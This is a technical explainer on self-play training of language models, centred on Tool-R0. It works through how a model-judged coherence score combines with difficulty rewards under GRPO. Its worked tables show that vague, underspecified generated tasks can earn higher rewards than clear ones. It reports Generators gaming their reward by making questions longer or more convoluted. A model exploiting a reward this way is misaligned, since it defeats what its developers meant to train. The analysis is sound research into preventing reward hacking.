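# Using a language model to judge the coherence of the tasks it generates for itself

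## Self-play training and the need to check generated questions

Self-play trains an AI system on material that the system produces itself. Its best-known successes are board-game programs that improved by playing against copies of themselves. Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Because a language model has no game to play, one copy of the model writes tasks, another tries to solve them, and researchers use the results to train both. The method is attractive mostly because it is cheaper than the usual alternative, which is paying people to write thousands of tasks and their correct answers.

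The copy that writes the tasks is the Generator, and the copy that solves them is the Solver. (Papers also call the Generator a Challenger, Proposer, Questioner or Conjecturer.) In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) start both from the same small model and repeat a three-stage round. First, they train the Generator for 50 steps while holding the Solver fixed. Then they freeze the Generator, have it write 10,000 candidate tasks, and filter these down to 2,000. Finally, they train the Solver on those 2,000, easier ones first. Some tasks that used to be hard are now easy for the improved Solver, so the Generator has to move on to others in the next round. People write the prompts and choose the list of subjects, but they don't write any of the tasks or answers.

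The method can work. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop on mathematics in *R-Zero*, and three rounds raised one of their models' average score on seven maths benchmarks from 49.2 to 54.7.

"Training" here means reinforcement learning. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes the language-model version as a one-step process in which the model receives a question and produces a response, and a function turns that response into a number, the reward. Training adjusts the model to increase its expected reward. In practice, the software samples several responses to one prompt, scores each, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Training uses only the reward to judge a response, so if a bad task earns a high reward for an unintended reason, the Generator will produce more tasks like it. Researchers call this reward hacking, where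 the measured reward rises but the thing it was supposed to measure does not improve.

The Solver's reward is fairly easy to design, because its answer either matches the answer key or doesn't. Designing a reward for the Generator is harder, because its output is a task and there is no answer key for whether a task is good.

### A tool-calling task and its gold answer

The tasks in Tool-R0 are about calling tools. A tool is a function that some other program can run, such as a weather lookup or a flight booking. The language model doesn't run it. It writes out the function's name and the values to put in, using JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. Each task has a user request in ordinary language, a menu of available functions, and a gold tool call, meaning the function name and arguments that the Generator puts forward as the correct answer. Here is an invented one, with the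 menu shortened:

```
Request:    Will it rain in Lisbon on 12 May?
Menu:       get_forecast(city, date)
            get_air_quality(city, date)
            list_events(city, date)
Gold call:  [{"name": "get_forecast",
              "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon", "date": "12 May"}}]
```

The Solver receives the request and the menu and has to come up with the call.

The "gold" answer comes from the same model that wrote the question, and that model can get it wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that in self-play generally, when both roles start from one pretrained model, they are equally prone to error, so there is no particular reason to trust the Generator's solution over the Solver's.

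Acikgoz and colleagues give one task as an example of their Generator's later, more sophisticated work. The request is for a round trip from New York to Paris in the first week of July 2023, for two people in business class, plus a hotel for one night, but the gold call books the flight for 1 June. A Solver that correctly answered "July" would be marked wrong.

### What a program can check

Ordinary code can easily catch many faults. Tool-R0's format check confirms that all the parts of the task are present and that the menu and the gold call parse as JSON. A second set of checks compares the parts. The function in the gold call must be on the menu (worth 0.4 of the validity reward), its required arguments must all be there (another 0.4), and every value in the call, except true/false and empty values, must appear in the request (0.2). These checks take little compute and rule out calls to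 functions that don't exist.

Now keep the menu and the gold call from the Lisbon example and change only the request.

| Request | Kind of task | JSON parses? | Function and required arguments | Values found in request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will it rain in Lisbon on 12 May?" | Specific | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| "I'm in Lisbon on 12 May, anything I should know?" | Vague | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| "User request here" | Placeholder | Yes | Pass | No |

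The second request gets full marks on every check, and a real person might well type it. But it is useless as a training task because nothing in it determines whether the forecast, the air quality or the list of events is the right thing to fetch. A vague task like this reads naturally but leaves out the details needed to determine one correct answer.

The third request is obviously junk, but it still scores 0.8 out of 1.0 for validity because it fails only the last check, which has the least weight. By the published formula, the same placeholder would score the full 1.0 if it were paired with a function that takes no arguments, because there would be no values to search for. Similarly, the request for a flight to Paris doesn't contain the string "2023-06-01", so it should fail the value check, but that failure lowers the score by only 0.2.

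The word "valid" has different meanings in this literature. *SPICE* (2025), a system whose Generator writes questions about documents and takes the answers from the text, counts a question as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. A nonsensical question can easily meet this definition. In *RISE* (2026), a system for models that also read images, the Generator's reward has a separate term for whether the question is semantically valid, in addition to a penalty for bad formatting.

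### Two meanings of "templated"

Acikgoz and colleagues say that their coherence score, the part of the reward that a language model assigns after reading the task, penalises "vague or templated questions". "Templated" can mean two different things, and what such a score can do depends on which is meant.

A "templated task" can mean leaked placeholder text. The Generator's prompt describes a slot for the user's request, and the Generator fills it with something like that description, such as "User request here" or the instruction "Generate a query about flights". Tool-R0's Generator prompt explicitly forbids such placeholders and instructions, which suggests that they occurred.

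A Generator can also produce questions that all follow one pattern and differ only in their details, such as "Will it rain in Lisbon on 12 May?" and "Will it rain in Oslo on 3 June?" Each question is a good task on its own, but two thousand of them make a bad training set. This is called mode collapse, and Acikgoz and colleagues report that their generators produced repetitive, narrow samples when they were given no explicit constraints.

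A judge that reads tasks one at a time can catch a leaked placeholder, but it can't detect a pattern repeated across tasks, because that requires comparing them. Three systems reduce this repetition without needing a person or model to judge whether a question makes sense. Before each task is written, Tool-R0 draws a specification that sets the subject domain (one of 32), the size of the menu and the number of calls. It later removes near-duplicates from the pool. R-Zero adds a penalty to the reward. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch that is in its group. If 40 questions out of 100 are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.4. *G-Zero* (2026), which trains on open-ended questions, uses almost the same penalty.

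### Why difficulty alone is a poor reward

What most of these systems do reward is difficulty. A task that the Solver always gets right teaches it nothing new, and a task that it never gets right gives it no success to learn from, so the Generator should aim somewhere between. The difficulty reward puts a number on that. In R-Zero, where the Generator supplies no answers, the software samples ten answers from the Solver and treats the most common one as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the reward is

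1 − 2 |*p* − ½|

which is 1 when half of the answers agree and 0 when all of them do.

Huang and colleagues support the halfway point with a theoretical argument. They cite work showing that the distance between the current Solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward with pass probability *p*. This variance is largest at *p* = ½, so the Solver should have the most to learn there.

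The value of *p* doesn't show why the Solver failed. The variance is the same whether the problem was hard, the gold answer was wrong, or the request had two reasonable readings and the Solver picked the unintended one.

Tool-R0 runs the Solver eight times on each task and gives the full difficulty reward of 1 when between a quarter and three quarters of the answers match the gold call. The reward falls smoothly outside that range. If the Solver gets the specific Lisbon request right all eight times, that task receives about 0.11 by Tool-R0's formula. Suppose that on the vague Lisbon request, the Solver calls the forecast four times and splits the other four calls between air quality and events. Half of the answers match, so that task receives 1. This part of the reward therefore favors the task that leaves out what the user wanted.

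These systems include guards against this problem, mostly at the hard end of the scale. Tool-R0 gives no reward for difficulty when none of the eight answers matches, because such a task is probably ambiguous or unsolvable. PasoDoble, the system in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), increases the Generator's reward as the Solver fails more often, but cuts it to zero below a minimum pass rate so that the Generator cannot gain from questions with incorrect answers. When R-Zero builds the Solver's training set, it keeps only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed.

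That filter does help. Without it, R-Zero's average on general reasoning fell from 30.4 to 24.3, although the filter also removes questions that are too easy, so ambiguous questions may not explain the whole drop. But many bad questions still pass. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and used GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the source of correct answers. The majority answers were right 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third. The filter's lower cut-off removes questions that confuse the Solver completely, but a question that confuses it half of the time passes and earns the highest reward.

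Generators do seem to find such openings. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly by becoming longer. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that theorem-writing Generators drifted into needlessly convoluted statements over long runs.

A clear question of the right difficulty may still teach the Solver nothing useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) raises this objection to any reward based only on success rate. It instead rewards the Generator when training on its task would push the Solver in the same direction as training on a fixed set of reference problems. This beat a difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. But the coding version needs an outside collection of problems with known solutions, which many self-play methods are designed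 to avoid.

### Asking a language model instead

Since code can't detect vague requests and the difficulty reward may even encourage them, these systems use a language model to read each task. This can be a separate model or the one that generated the task. A judge is a language model prompted to score a text, and it needs no special training for the role.

Some judges have a correct answer to compare against. When Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on maths benchmarks, they had GPT-4o decide whether each final answer meant the same as the known solution, which mostly involves recognising that "0.5" and "one half" are equal. A reference-free judge has no independently established answer. Tool-R0's judge is reference-free even though it sees a gold call, because the Generator produced that call and the judge has to assess it as part of the task. The current Solver acts as the judge, reading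 the request, the menu and the gold call and replying with a whole number from 1 to 5.

There is a decent argument that a model could judge its own tasks, because checking is often easier than doing. Chen and colleagues discuss this as the generator-verifier gap. They note that running tests on a program is easier than writing it, but checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it. Judging a task is probably sometimes easier than doing it and sometimes about as hard. Spotting the placeholder "User request here" takes almost no skill. Noticing that the request has July and the call has June takes a careful comparison of two strings. To see that "anything I should know?" could call for any of three functions, the judge more or less has to attempt the task and consider answers other than the one given.

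The counterargument is that a vague task looks fine, since it is grammatical, sounds like something a person would ask, and seems to fit the tool call beside it. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, list coherence among the criteria that have no ground truth, and warn that models trained to score such criteria tend to learn stylistic patterns instead of the quality of the content. In Tool-R0, the judge and the Generator also started as the same model, so the judge may well accept the vague requests that the Generator produces. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their coherence and validity signals "may miss subtle failures".

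So can the model that will train on these tasks tell the good ones from the ones that only read well?

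## How the score becomes a reward

A judge that can tell a vague task from a clear one helps only if its score changes what the Generator learns. Suppose Tool-R0's judge works as intended on the two Lisbon requests. It gives a 5 to the clear one, about rain on 12 May, and a 3 to the vague one ("anything I should know?"), because its instructions prescribe a 3 for a vague question with a matching call. The training software then adds each score to the request's other rewards, and the vague request can still end up with the higher total.

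### The formulas

Acikgoz and colleagues turn the coherence score *s* into the coherence reward by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4:

r_sem = (*s* − 1) / 4

A score of 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 0.25, 3 becomes 0.5, 4 becomes 0.75 and 5 becomes 1.

The difficulty reward depends on *p*, the share of the Solver's eight attempts that match the gold call. Outside the band from 0.25 to 0.75, it falls away along a bell curve with a width of 0.12:

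```
r_diff = 0                                   if no attempt matches
r_diff = exp( -(p - 0.25)^2 / (2 x 0.12^2) ) if p is below 0.25
r_diff = 1                                   if p is from 0.25 to 0.75
r_diff = exp( -(p - 0.75)^2 / (2 x 0.12^2) ) if p is above 0.75
```

Eight attempts allow only nine values of *p*, so the reward is always one of four numbers: 0 for no matches, 0.581 for one or seven, 1 for two to six, and 0.114 for eight. The range that earns the full reward is wide because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the Solver's true success rate. If that rate is one half, the Solver will get between two and six matches about 93% of the time, so chance rarely lowers the task's reward.

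The whole reward for a generated task is a plain sum:

R = r_fmt + r_valid + r_diff + r_sem

The format reward, r_fmt, gives one point for each of three format checks (the parts, the menu and the gold call). Validity, difficulty and coherence are worth up to one point each, so coherence accounts for a sixth of the maximum reward of 6.

The published training curves don't fit this scale. Acikgoz and colleagues report that the Generator's total reward reaches about 0.98 and that format compliance reaches its ceiling in the first round. By the equations, format alone would then contribute 3. The plotted total must therefore be on another scale, perhaps an average of components that each run from 0 to 1. Dividing the whole sum by 6 wouldn't affect training, as explained below. But if the software divides only the format reward by 3, the Generator loses a third of a point instead of a whole point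 for a menu that doesn't parse, and coherence counts for more by comparison. The calculations here follow the equations.

### How a vague task outscores a clear one

Both Lisbon requests get full marks for format and validity, so the difference between them comes from difficulty and coherence. Acikgoz and colleagues call the sum of these two the curriculum reward. Here is every value it can take:

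| Coherence score | No matches | 1 or 7 matches | 2 to 6 matches | 8 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.581 | 2.000 | 1.114 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 1.331 | 1.750 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1.081 | 1.500 | 0.614 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.831 | 1.250 | 0.364 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0.114 |

If the Solver gets the clear request right all eight times, that task earns 1 + 0.114 = 1.114. If it matches the gold call on half of its attempts at the vague request, the vague task earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The vague task earns more even though the judge detected the problem and took off two points.

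A stricter judge wouldn't help much, because the vague task still earns 1.25 with a score of 2. It earns less than the clear question only if the judge gives it a 1, and the judge's instructions reserve that score for template errors and for calls that have nothing to do with the request. Even the placeholder "User request here" could earn more than the clear question. It gets full marks for validity when the function takes no arguments, so it also earns 1.25 if the Solver guesses the right function two to six times out of eight and the judge gives it a 2.

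However, the clear request would earn more than the vague one if it were only slightly harder. A single failure by the Solver in eight attempts is enough, raising the clear request's reward to 1.581. Averaged over many sets of eight attempts, the two requests earn the same when the Solver's true success rate on the clear one is about 90%. A clear task inside the band earns 2, the maximum. The sum therefore gives a vague task a higher reward than an easy clear one.

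That is still a problem, because the Generator can get into the band in two ways. It can write a clear request that is hard for the Solver, perhaps with several conditions and two calls that depend on each other, or it can take an easy request and leave out a detail. The reward for the second is half a point lower, but it probably requires much less skill, particularly for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Acikgoz and colleagues mainly use.

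### What the Generator learns from a group of four

The Generator doesn't learn from these totals directly. Tool-R0 trains it with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares outputs written for the same prompt. The software has the Generator write four tasks from one specification. It computes each task's reward and then its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

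The update makes tasks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain by changing the probability of a piece of text.

Take four tasks with full marks for format and validity:

| Task | Coherence score | Matches | Curriculum reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
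| Clear, occasionally missed | 5 | 7 of 8 | 1.581 | 0.76 |
| Vague | 3 | 4 of 8 | 1.500 | 0.62 |
| Template error, always solved | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0.114 | −1.71 |
| Good question, small flaw in the call | 4 | 7 of 8 | 1.331 | 0.34 |

The mean is 1.13 and the standard deviation is 0.59. The vague task is reinforced about four fifths as strongly as the best task, and nearly twice as strongly as the good question with a small flaw. The Generator therefore learns to write vague tasks more often, although the judge scored this one in the middle of its scale.

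(These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of tasks. *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies a related method to the design of molecules, uses this version. Dividing by one less than the number of tasks, as some software does, gives 0.65, 0.54, −1.48 and 0.29. The signs and the order stay the same.)

The result depends heavily on the rest of the group. If the template error is replaced with a clear task inside the band, which earns 2, the mean rises to 1.60. The vague task's reward is still 1.5, but its advantage is now −0.42, and the update makes it less likely. Early in training, when a small model still writes many broken tasks, a vague but well-formed task will often be above the group's average, so the updates will favor it. If the Generator later learns to write clear and moderately hard tasks most of the time, the same formula will start to make vague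 tasks less likely. But the Generator may never get that far if the early updates have already taught it to be vague.

### What cancels out

Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, adding the same amount to every reward has no effect. For example, replacing (*s* − 1)/4 with *s*/4 would raise every task's reward and the group's mean by 0.25, so the advantages would stay the same. Dividing every reward by the same number, such as dividing the whole sum by 6, has no effect either, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the differences from the mean.

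A judge that gives all four tasks the same score, whether 5 or 2, also has no influence on that update. The coherence reward is then constant, and difficulty decides the ranking. A judge can be far too lenient and still be useful, as long as it gives clear tasks higher scores than vague ones written for the same specification.

This results from comparing within small groups. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a self-play system with a separate judging role, instead compares each question with the average for all the outputs of the question-writing role. If every question from one prompt were equally vague, that method could still penalize them relative to clearer questions from other prompts.

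The value of one rubric point (one step on the judge's scale from 1 to 5) relative to the other rewards affects training. In Tool-R0, a point is worth 0.25. In the Lisbon comparison, the clear task scores two rubric points higher than the vague one, but its difficulty reward is 0.886 lower, so its total reward is higher only if a point is worth more than 0.443. That would require a weight of about 1.8 on the coherence reward, while Tool-R0 uses 1. With a weight of 2, the total reward is 2.114 for the clear task and 2 for the vague one.

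The effect of the coherence score also depends on how much the other rewards vary. *Decomposer* (2026), a system that converts written music into programs, warns that a component with high variance can dominate the advantage when the software adds rewards before normalising them. In Tool-R0, the format reward is the most likely to do this. Suppose the third task in the group has a gold call that doesn't parse, so that it earns 2 points for format and nothing else, while the other three have totals between 5.3 and 5.6. The standard deviation rises from 0.59 to 1.51, and the half point that the vague task lost on coherence shrinks from 0.84 standard deviations to 0.33. While a Generator is still learning to produce valid JSON, its coherence score therefore has little effect on which well-formed tasks it learns to imitate.

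### Where rescaling does matter

The "minus 1" stops being harmless when a system compares the score with a fixed cut-off. Multi-Agent Evolve's judge scores questions from 1 to 10, and the software adds a question to the training pool only if its quality is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are two natural ways to get from one scale to the other:

| Score | *s*/10 | Passes 0.7? | (*s* − 1)/9 | Passes 0.7? |
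|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | No | 0.56 | No |
| 7 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.67 | No |
| 8 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.78 | Yes |

The choice of conversion affects whether a question enters the pool only when its score is 7. The judge's instructions place reasonable but ambiguous questions between 4 and 7 and reserve 8 to 10 for clear ones. Dividing by 10 lets the highest-scoring ambiguous questions into the pool, while the other conversion keeps all ambiguous questions out. The judge might well give a 7 to a vague but well-written question, so this seemingly minor line of code could determine how many such questions reach the Solver.

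Tool-R0 applies no such cut-off to coherence. Its filter checks candidate tasks for structural faults, duplicates, agreement with the gold call and a mix of difficulties, so a task with a low coherence score can still enter the Solver's training set. The low score can only make the Generator less likely to write similar tasks.

### Getting more out of one judgement

Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 are coarse, so ties are common. Before a language model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and the software can use these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the scores. Suppose the judge gives one task probabilities of 5%, 10%, 40%, 35% and 10% for the scores 1 to 5, and another task 10%, 35%, 45%, 10% and 0%. The most likely score is 3 for both, so they get the same coherence reward. The averages are 3.35 and 2.55, which would make the rewards differ by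 0.2.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), using pairs of responses for which people had marked the better one. The average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judge scored each response separately without writing out its reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. On a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. Ties were still common on a 99-point scale, at 20% and 24%.

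Wang and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason before scoring narrowed its spread of probabilities and often lowered accuracy. With averaging, Llama's accuracy was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. Tool-R0's judge is prompted to give only the number, so it should keep the wider spread. Penalising doubt often helped too, for instance by lowering the average when the judge put some probability on much lower scores. This might suit vague tasks, if the judge is at least slightly unsure about them.

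These experiments measured how often a judge agreed with people about responses. They didn't involve training a model on the scores or judging whether tasks were well posed. Averaging also can't correct a judge that is confidently wrong. If the judge puts 95% of its probability on a score of 5 for a vague request, the average will also be close to 5.

Scoring a task repeatedly estimates the same average but takes more computation. If the software samples each score at random according to the judge's probabilities, the first task above gets a 3.35 on average, but single scores vary with a standard deviation of nearly one rubric point, or 0.24 in the reward. That is three times the 0.081 gap between the clear task and the vague one in the group of four, so one unusually high or low score could easily reverse their order. Averaging eight scores would cut this noise to about 0.085. Tool-R0 already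 runs the Solver eight times to estimate difficulty, but it takes only one score for coherence. If the judge only outputs a number, reading off the probabilities gives the exact average in a single pass. Repeated scoring is more useful when the judge reasons first, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning. Neither method corrects errors that the judge makes every time.

### Normalising each reward separately

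GRPO, as it is usually applied, adds up the rewards and then normalises the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loses information. In the paper's simplest case, a model produces two outputs, each of which can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one output earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. The paper's method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results, so an output that earns both rewards gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. Finally, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

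Liu and colleagues tested separate normalisation on tool calling, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and group size of four that Tool-R0 uses. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with separate normalisation and 30.2% with ordinary GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% against 76.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points in accuracy. When they tried the simpler fix of not dividing by the standard deviation, the smaller model failed to learn the format, with 0% correct. But both of their rewards compared a Solver's output with fixed requirements or known answers, rather than coming from a judge. *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators, uses the method with scores from a model that reads images, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues give.

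For a coherence score, the benefit is that a broken gold call can no longer drown it out. In the group with the unparseable call, the vague task's half-point loss on coherence was worth 0.33 standard deviations. With separate normalisation it would be worth 1.35. The difficulty reward gets the same treatment, though, and the vague task does well there. In the original group of four, the normalised rewards work out as follows:

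| Task | Difficulty | Coherence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, occasionally missed | 0.04 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Vague | 1.37 | −0.17 | 1.21 |
| Template error, always solved | −1.45 | −1.52 | −2.97 |
| Good question, small flaw in the call | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The clear task and the vague one are now nearly equal, so separate normalisation has made the result slightly worse. It gives each reward equal weight within the group and can't account for the fact that a task's difficulty is meaningful only if the task is coherent.

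Normalisation has another weakness when the scores are noisy, because it can turn a one-point difference caused by noise into the same advantage as a real difference in quality. If the judge gives three tasks a 3 and one a 4, the last gets a coherence advantage of 1.73, the same as if the scores were three 1s and a 5.

The method also does not fully solve the problem of equal totals. When two rewards always add up to the same total, one rises by as much as the other falls, so with equal weights their normalised values cancel and the advantages are zero. This happens unless a developer weights the rewards differently or there is a third reward that varies. Liu and colleagues give the example of three outputs, two of which earn only the first of two rewards while the other earns only the second. They write that their method, unlike GRPO, would not give all three an advantage of zero, but with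 only these two rewards, equally weighted, it would.

Keeping the judge's score separate from the other rewards makes it possible to weight them differently. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one model both to write tools and to use them. A judge rates each new tool's quality from 0 to 1. The software halves the rating if the tool's code and its description disagree, and replaces it with −0.5 if the code has a syntax error. Training uses this rating as a separate reward from the one for whether the tool works, with its own coefficient.

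Accuracy on types of problem the model had not trained on was 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without it. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 40.4% on questions about large tables and didn't change on questions about images. This is decent evidence that a judge's score can help. Tam and colleagues compared having a judge with having none, though, so their results don't show whether keeping the score separate helps. Adding it to the other rewards might work just as well. Their main judge was also a 30-billion-parameter model, much larger than the model being trained, whereas the judge in Tool-R0 is no larger than the Generator.

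### Making difficulty depend on coherence

When rewards are added together, a good difficulty score can offset a poor coherence score. A developer can prevent this by making one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues describe the general form, in which an easier reward counts only if a more important one reaches a threshold. They tested it on mathematics, where they wanted correct, short answers. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour, because short answers were so much easier to produce than correct ones. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were too long.

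In self-play, the same idea would reward difficulty only when the task is coherent. The two Lisbon requests show why the details matter. The last column covers the case where the judge mistakenly gives the vague request a 5.

| How the rewards combine | Clear, always solved, scored 5 | Vague, half solved, scored 3 | Vague, half solved, scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty + coherence (Tool-R0) | 1.114 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
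| Difficulty + 2 × coherence | 2.114 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Difficulty × coherence | 0.114 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (Format + validity + difficulty) × coherence | 4.114 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Coherence, plus difficulty if the score is 4 or 5 | 1.114 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Multiplying only the difficulty reward by coherence favors the vague task by more than four to one, because the clear task is easy and its difficulty reward is small even with perfect coherence. If coherence multiplies everything else as well, the clear task wins comfortably, because it keeps all 4 points for format and validity while the vague task loses half of them. Scaling coherence as (*s* − 1)/4 means that a score of 1 removes the entire reward, whereas *s*/5 would leave a fifth of it.

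The threshold in the last row also ranks the clear task first, but it makes the reward jump at the cutoff. For a task of medium difficulty, moving from a 3 to a 4 raises the curriculum reward from 0.5 to 1.75, so a one-point error by the judge there has a large effect. Acikgoz and colleagues have some evidence that such jumps do harm. When they replaced the gradual slopes of the difficulty reward with hard cutoffs, the Solver's average accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.1%, although they give no error bars. A hard cutoff on coherence might be worse, because the coherence score rests on one judgement, while the difficulty estimate rests on eight attempts.

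Three of the five rules rank the clear request above the vague one when the judge gives the vague one a 3, but none do when the judge gives it a 5.

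## What Tool-R0's results show about the coherence score

The calculations so far show what Tool-R0's formula rewards once the judge has given a score, but not which scores the judge gave in real training or whether those scores made the Solver any better. Acikgoz and colleagues trained four small models with the full system and got good results. They never tested the coherence reward separately, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

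### The benchmark results

Tool-R0 tested each Solver on five tool-calling benchmarks after three rounds of self-play: ToolAlpaca, Seal-Tools, NexusRaven, API-Bank and SNIPS. A program compared the function names, arguments and values in the Solver's calls with known answers from outside the self-play loop. The table gives both the published averages and recalculated ones, because some of the published averages don't match the five published scores.

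| Model | Published average, before and after | Mean of the five scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 15.47 → 30.57 | 15.47 → 31.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.85 → 47.84 | 24.85 → 47.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 43.97 → 48.50 | 43.78 → 48.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.12 → 40.47 | 37.93 → 42.52 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model, the main one in the study, nearly doubled its accuracy. The two 3-billion-parameter models gained only about 4.5 points each.

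Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of four existing curated datasets. The best average, 46.06, came from a dataset of 4,000 examples. Tool-R0's average is 1.78 points higher than this as published and 1.22 points higher as recalculated. Compared with the model trained on that dataset, Tool-R0 scored about 10 points higher on Seal-Tools, about 6 higher on SNIPS, less than a point higher on ToolAlpaca and NexusRaven, and about 11 lower on API-Bank. Seal-Tools is the only benchmark on which Tool-R0 beat all four models trained on curated data.

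This is decent evidence that the generated tasks taught the Solver something. Acikgoz and colleagues think the tasks worked because they cover the benchmarks' subject matter more evenly than the curated data does, citing measurements of text similarity. But text similarity depends on topic and wording, so a vague question about the weather in Lisbon could resemble a benchmark question about as closely as a clear one does. The measurements therefore can't show that the judge kept vague questions out.

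### The missing ablation

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system and repeats the training, to see how much that part contributed. Acikgoz and colleagues ran four, all on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Change | Average accuracy | Drop in points | Generator's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for both roles | 30.42 | 17.42 | All kept |
| Generator never trained | 41.65 | 6.19 | None used |
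| No difficulty reward | 43.54 | 4.30 | Format, validity, coherence |
| Difficulty reward with hard edges | 44.10 | 3.74 | All kept, one altered |

None of the four ablations in the Tool-R0 paper removes the coherence reward alone, and Acikgoz and colleagues list the same four on their project website. The contribution of the coherence reward is therefore unmeasured.

The run with the untrained Generator comes closest to a test of the coherence score. The Generator wrote tasks from its prompt and received no reward, yet the Solver still reached 41.65, a gain of 16.80 points and almost three quarters of the full system's gain. The prompt still banned placeholders, and the filters described below presumably still removed bad tasks, so a good part of the quality control may not need a coherence reward.

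The run without the difficulty reward scored 1.89 points higher than this. Its Generator learned from format, validity and coherence, so those three rewards together seem to add about two points when difficulty isn't rewarded. The results don't show how much of that comes from coherence, and its contribution could even be negative. The figure also doesn't carry over to the full system. Coherence might matter more there, because the difficulty reward can favor vague tasks and something has to counteract that, or it might matter less, if the difficulty reward usually outweighs it.

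A fifth run, with only the coherence reward removed, would address this directly. It would need to be repeated several times because the effect may be small. Acikgoz and colleagues mention low variance in preliminary repetitions but don't publish a full error analysis, so a gap of 1.89 points could be partly due to chance.

Two other self-play systems offer indirect evidence. *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which also trains models to call tools, reports a loss of 3.2 points when neither role receives further training. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), an untrained Generator made from a 3-billion-parameter base model could leave the Solver worse off. The paper's explanation is that bad tasks can pile up because simple language-processing tools check them, rather than a language model. This explanation is untested, but if it is correct,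 it is a reason to use a language model as a judge.

### What a coherence reward of 0.5 means

Acikgoz and colleagues plot the average coherence reward over training. In one passage they write that it stays at 0.5 throughout, and they take this as confirmation that the tasks remained valid while getting harder. In two other passages about the same plot, they write that it rises.

If the plot uses the published formula, a reward of 0.5 is an average score of 3. The judge's instructions assign a 3 to a question that is "vague or simple" and has a matching call. If every task scored 3, the judge would have rated all of the Generator's tasks vague or simple, which would not show that the tasks are valid. But the average would also be 3 if half of the tasks in a batch scored 5 and half scored 1. If every task gets a 3, the scores cancel within each group and the judge has no influence on training,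 whereas a mix of 5s and 1s gives it a lot of influence.

The plot may also use a different scale. Acikgoz and colleagues report that difficulty and coherence together come to about 0.9, and they call this successful optimization of both. That would be an odd description if the maximum were 2, as it is in the equations. Perhaps the software halves each part so that the sum runs from 0 to 1. In that case 0.5 is the highest value possible, and the judge was giving nearly every task a 5. The reported total of 0.98 roughly fits this, since full marks for format and validity averaged with 0.9 give 0.97. (It doesn't prove it, because the software could have averaged the three numbers without halving anything.)

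So the same point on the plot could mean that the judge gave the typical task a middling score, or that it gave almost every task a high one. A count of how many tasks received each score would show which is true, and would be especially useful if it also showed how often the four tasks in a group received different scores.

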